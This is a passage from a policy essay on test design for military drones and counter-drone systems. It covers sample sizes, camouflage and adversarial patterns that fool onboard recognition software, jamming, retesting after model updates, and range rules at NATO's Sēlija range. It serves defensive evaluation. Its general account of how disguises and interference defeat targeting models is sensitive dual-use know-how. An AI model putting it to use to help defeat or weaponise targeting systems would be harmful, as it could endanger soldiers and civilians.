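Testers of counter-drone equipment need realistic drones for the same reason. In the first round of trials at NATO's range at Sēlija in Latvia, more than 90% of electronic-warfare products failed, according to UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*. Many companies had designed their products to stop commercial drones, but the range used heavily modified battlefield drones that hopped between non-standard frequencies.

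The 90% figure comes from Major Modris Kairišs, who leads the Latvian centre that runs the range. The article doesn't say how many products were tested or what counted as failure, but the figure is the clearest public example of how a more realistic threat changes a test's result. But several companies declined to return for the second round for fear of damaging their reputations. Kairišs replied that the range was a place to improve products, not to sell them. A test centre that publishes every failure may end up with fewer products to test.

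Testers should also attack several functions in the same run, because one part of a system can hide the weakness of another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone's software recognises 85% of plain trucks and 55% of striped ones, and that an operator with working video spots 80% of the trucks the software misses. With striped trucks and no jamming, the software and operator together find 91%. With plain trucks and a jammed link, the software alone finds 85%. Both results look acceptable, but with striped trucks and a jammed link, the software finds only 55%.

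The American instruction already requires live-fire testers to examine coordinated attacks where they apply. The drawback is that every combination needs its own flights.

### An illustrative calculation of how many flights a test needs

Suppose a drone must complete four stages, and its success at each is independent of the others. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Stage | Plain trucks | Striped trucks |
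|---|---|---|
| Reaches the area | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps its link until it can lock on | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recognises the truck | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Holds the lock and hits | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole mission | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The last row is the product of the other four. Stripes cut recognition by 30 percentage points, but the mission success rate falls by only 19 points because many drones fail at another stage whatever the truck looks like. This makes the effect of the stripes harder to detect.

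Testers usually want a low risk of both false alarms and missed effects. A common standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one of the expected size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two mission success rates, the number of flights needed against each kind of truck is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

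The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. With success rates of 0.551 and 0.356, n is about 100, or 200 flights in all.

A 20-flight demonstration, with ten flights against each kind of truck, would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Even 20 flights against each would detect it only about one time in four. With that many flights, testers could reliably detect the paint's effect only if it cut mission success from 55% to about 16%.

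Public demonstrations are often smaller still. C4ISRNET's *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026) describes a day at Sēlija in May when a Swedish interceptor, the Kreuger 100, succeeded in two of three simulated attacks. If those were random trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 9% to 99%. The head of another company, Eraser, saw his interceptor bring down its target but wasn't sure whether the interceptor had been flying autonomously or under manual control. A test of the software would have to record the control mode for every attempt.

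Testers need fewer flights if they record each stage separately. To detect the fall in recognition from 85% to 55%, they need about 33 attempts against each kind of truck. Since 72% of drones in the example get far enough to attempt recognition, that takes about 46 flights instead of 100. Crews could also fly past trucks repeatedly without attacking them, as long as they vary the truck and the light.

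Testing still needs to include some complete missions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component may not directly reflect how well the whole system works in operations.

Testing combined attacks requires considerably more flights. To measure the average effects of stripes and jamming, 200 flights would be enough, with 50 for each combination of plain or striped trucks and clear or jammed links. But testers would need roughly 800 flights to detect that jamming makes the effect of stripes about 19 points worse. Few programmes could fly that many for every pair of threats, so testers should choose combinations they have a specific reason to expect will cause trouble, such as disguise and a lost video link.

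### Deceptions that the developer hasn't seen

In the Dutch camouflage experiment, a detector lost about a third of its score on vehicles hidden in ways absent from its training images. A portrayal should therefore include some disguises that the developer could not have trained on, alongside those already seen in Ukraine.

Paint, nets and plywood are cheap, but a disguise won't surprise the developer again once testers show why its drone missed a truck. The developer can then add similar pictures to the training data, and the next test needs a new disguise. If testers don't explain the miss, the developer can't easily fix the problem. One solution is to reveal some of the disguises after each round and keep the others secret for a later test.

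Testers also can't be sure that a disguise is new to a model unless they know what was in its training data. The US manual tells them to seek access to that data through the contract. That may be difficult for a model trained on Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, because companies can't download the images and so can't hand them over. A buyer could instead ask Ukraine to list the types of camouflage in the dataset, or to search it for examples similar to those planned for the test.

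Testers should compare each disguise with a plain control. The study of printable patterns subtracted the failures caused by an ordinary decal, and testers could do the same with a truck painted a single unfamiliar colour. If the drone misses that truck as often as a striped one, the problem is probably a narrow training set, and the pattern itself matters little.

The scene should also include objects that the drone ought to ignore, such as tractors, buses and decoys. Otherwise, a developer could score well by making the software accept almost anything with wheels as a target, and the test would miss an error that could kill civilians.

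### An opposing force free to change between runs

Russia moved from jamming radio links to painting trucks because its crews could see what was failing and try something else. The opposing force similarly needs to be able to adapt between runs, for example by moving a jammer, covering a vehicle or placing a decoy on the route where a drone paused. Ukrainian crews could do some of this in exercises, though apparently never against a trained model.

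When the opposing force is free to try many tactics, it is more likely to mistake luck for success. A drone that normally succeeds 55% of the time will fail three times in a row about 9% of the time. If the opposing force tries ten useless tactics in three runs each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will seem to beat the drone every time. Free play should therefore be followed by a fixed series with enough flights to check the most promising tactics.

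American rules allow improvisation but slow it down. Under the Pentagon instruction, testers must consult the test agency's commander before departing from an approved operational test plan. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must also agree if the programme is on its oversight list. If the test leader can't reach DOT&E's representatives in time, the changed run may go ahead, but the leader must tell them as soon as possible.

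Planners could avoid most of these delays with a plan that fixes the safety limits, maximum jamming power and available equipment, but leaves timing, position and disguise to the opposing force. The instruction doesn't discuss this arrangement, but its rules on changing plans don't seem to prevent it.

Finding suitable people may be harder. A good opposing force needs drone pilots, jammer crews and someone who understands how recognition software fails. JATEC lists developing opposing forces for NATO exercises among its activities for 2026, so it could help with the pilots and jammer crews. It doesn't mention attacks on trained models, so testers may need to recruit people with that expertise from universities or research institutes.

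### Retesting after each model update

A model retrained to recognise striped trucks may get worse at recognising plain ones. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. British policy therefore requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update. The American manual requires test plans to state when developers retrain a model and how testers will check it afterwards.

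If a company updated its model every month and each update needed 200 flights, it would have to fly 2,400 a year. It could make fewer flights by replaying the same stored video through every new version and flying only when the scores change or the update affects how the drone steers. Because the old and new versions process identical video, differences in weather or pilot skill can't affect the comparison.

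The replay should run on the drone's onboard computer. Developers often compress a model to fit a small processor, and the compressed version may make different mistakes. British rules also require teams that test software on one system and use it on another to analyse the differences.

Stored video gradually loses its value as a test. Developers who see their score after every update will tend to keep the changes that raise it, even if they never see the video. Under the American manual, testers' independent data is expected to grow over time, but testers should also replace some of it.

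Regular retesting needs staff, and the Pentagon has cut DOT&E, the office that oversees its operational tests. DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The armed services' own agencies carry out the tests, so retesting can continue, but with less independent scrutiny.

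There is also political pressure to move faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reports that a January 2026 directive made the Pentagon's chief AI office responsible for "eliminating blockers", meaning policies or other barriers to experimenting with AI or putting it into service. The article doesn't identify testing as a blocker, but a programme manager with a deadline might well see a monthly retest as one.

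The Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of 2026. GAO had recommended that testers work in repeated cycles and use digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system that engineers keep updating with that system's data. A digital twin could reduce the cost of retesting if it reproduces the camera and software accurately.

### An expiry date on every threat description

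A system whose software stays the same can also become less effective when the enemy changes. The American instruction tells programme managers to set triggers for a new evaluation, such as the passage of time, but lets them decide how long that period should be.

An expiry date makes that decision explicit. The periods below are unofficial suggestions based on how quickly each kind of information seems to go out of date.

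| Threat description | Review after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jammers' frequencies, power and positions | 3 months | Russia needed 6 to 12 weeks in 2023 to counter a new drone link or navigation system |
| Paint, nets and decoys | 6 months, or when a new pattern appears | Nobody has published a rate, but repainting vehicles probably takes longer than changing a radio |
| Speed and height of enemy drones | 6 months, or when a new type appears | Russia is already switching to jet-powered drones |
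| Links weaken as the drone approaches a jammer | No fixed date | This follows from physics |

Each period should run from the date when someone observed the threat, not from the date of the report.

Testers can keep using a threat description after it expires, because an army may keep old jammers for years and a drone should still be able to resist them. But the manufacturer should no longer be able to cite a pass against those jammers as evidence that its product resists current jamming.

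Frequent changes to the threats make it hard to tell whether a drone has improved since last year or merely faced easier ones. Keeping a small set of runs unchanged, perhaps one in five, would allow that comparison. Otherwise, frequent changes mainly require people to collect new information and rebuild the threats. NATO's Sēlija range had five campaigns planned for 2026, one every two months from March to November. That would be often enough for the three-month reviews if new information from Ukraine arrived in time.

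### Where allies can jam, and what simulation can replace

Jamming on a military range can disrupt satellite navigation for aircraft far outside it. An airliner at an altitude of 10 km has a direct line of sight to a transmitter on the ground up to roughly 400 km away, even if the test itself covers only a few kilometres of moorland.

In Britain, the Defence Electromagnetic Authority oversees permission for such tests. Ofcom's *GPS jamming exercises* (2023) explains that the process involves the defence ministry, air traffic controllers, the aviation regulator and Trinity House, which runs lighthouses. Using a jammer without permission is an offence. The British technology trade association TechUK (2026) reports that most European countries ban the sale and use of jammers, so a company generally can't test against one on its own land.

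A British exercise in June 2025, Rock Lobster, gives an idea of the limits. The defence ministry jammed satellite navigation and drone control signals within a five-kilometre radius at Sennybridge in Wales, between 8 am and 5 pm, according to the Cornish Times' *Ministry of Defence exercise could disrupt GPS services in Devon and Cornwall*. BBC News' *Warning MoD weapons test could scramble GPS* reports that the aviation regulator alerted pilots and drone operators as far away as Devon and Cornwall.

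These limits would suit a test of an FPV drone's final approach, but would be much less suited to testing a long-range drone that has to cross the roughly 60 km of Russian jamming along the border. At 100 km/h, a drone would cross a ten-kilometre zone in six minutes and the Russian zone in 36. The daytime hours also rule out testing visual navigation at night.

UK Defence Journal reports that a political decision exempted Sēlija from the usual limits on airspace and electronic-warfare testing, so companies can arrange tests there within days rather than the months it takes in some other European countries. Sēlija is one of five pilot ranges that NATO has set up for new technology (NATO, 2026). The others cover cyber defence, communications, underwater systems and shallow waters, so Sēlija seems the most natural place to test how drones cope with jamming and disguise together.

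Allies can also use the range without changing their own laws. The Netherlands signed a letter of intent in May 2026 for its forces to do so. Four of the 17 companies at the March campaign were Ukrainian, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter-drone problem*. Their participation may help the range keep its threats current.

Jammed drones can also leave the range. In spring 2026, Ukrainian drones repeatedly strayed into Latvia, and C4ISRNET reports that Russian jamming had probably diverted them. A range therefore needs a reliable way to end a flight even when the drone has lost its link and its position. CNAS recommends that test safety rules reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems, which have no pilot on board. That could make testing faster, but people on the ground still need protection.

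Some of the testing can move indoors. Defence Procurement International's *Europe's largest anti-jamming test facility to be built at Boscombe Down* describes a British plan for a £20 million hangar that reduces reflections and stops radio waves from escaping. Engineers could expose a drone's receivers to strong jamming there without affecting aircraft outside, but they couldn't reproduce a ten-minute flight or the way a hill blocks a signal.

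Simulation can also create realistic scenarios with more threats than testers could assemble on an open-air range. DOT&E concluded that it could test the F-35 fighter adequately only because a simulator made such scenarios possible. A drone programme might use the same approach to try thousands of jammer positions, then fly against the few that disrupted the drone most.

| Part of the portrayal | What can move indoors or into software | What still needs flights |
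|---|---|---|
| Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation | The receiver's response to strong or false signals | Drift over a real route, with wind and vibration |
| Jamming of the radio link | The radio's response to many kinds of interference | The effects of terrain, reflections and low flight |
| Paint, nets and decoys | Replays of recorded or edited video after each update | New disguises in real light, from real angles |
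| A free opposing force | A first search through possible tactics | Crews reacting to what the drone does |

Simulated pictures are probably the least reliable substitute. The British policy warns that software may rely on different features from the ones a person notices, so a picture that looks realistic to a tester may still mislead the model. Woo and Lee compared two adversarial patterns, and the one that did better in simulation did worse on real cars. A tester who relied on the simulation would have prepared for the weaker threat.

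American rules require testers to check a simulation against real data and approve it for a particular use before they can rely on its results. For recognition software, they could photograph the same disguised vehicles on the range and in the simulator and compare the model's errors. If the model misses different vehicles in each, the simulator isn't ready to replace flights, even if the overall scores match.

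### Would this only prepare allies for the last war?

A threat portrayal copied from Ukraine could prepare armies for threats that have since changed. Interceptors made for propeller-driven Shaheds may be too slow for the jet-powered drones that Russia is introducing. Two German companies flew faster interceptors at Sēlija in May 2026, but neither tried to hit a target. Testing these interceptors only against slow targets would show little about how well they work against jet-powered drones.

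The objection is strongest against particular settings, such as a list of frequencies or a pattern of stripes, and an expiry date partly addresses it. It is weaker against the functions that the portrayal attacks. Any enemy's drone that relies on a camera still has to recognise objects in the image, and any that relies on a radio link can still lose that link.

It's also unclear what testers should use instead. The American instruction calls for testers to focus on emerging and projected threats, but projections may be wrong, whereas the threats seen in Ukraine have at least been observed. Those threats also still matter for testing, because a drone that can't cope with a jammer Russia already has isn't ready for a better one.

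The more serious danger is that developers will train their systems to pass a test based on Ukrainian evidence. Testers can measure this by including disguises and interference that nobody has yet used in Ukraine. If a drone recognises 85% of vehicles in familiar camouflage but only 50% in new camouflage of similar difficulty, its developers have probably trained it too narrowly on the disguises used in Ukraine. Closer scores would make it more likely that the drone could also recognise another enemy's vehicles. No test can cover every trick, and British policy accepts that developers are unlikely to identify every input outside a system's intended design.

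Test flights are limited, so how many should be flown against Russian threats depends on where a force expects to fight. German testers, whose army is buying attack drones for its brigade in Lithuania, have good reason to use most of their flights on Russian methods. Marines preparing for the Pacific might use fewer, and use the rest to test target recognition against open water and links over longer distances.
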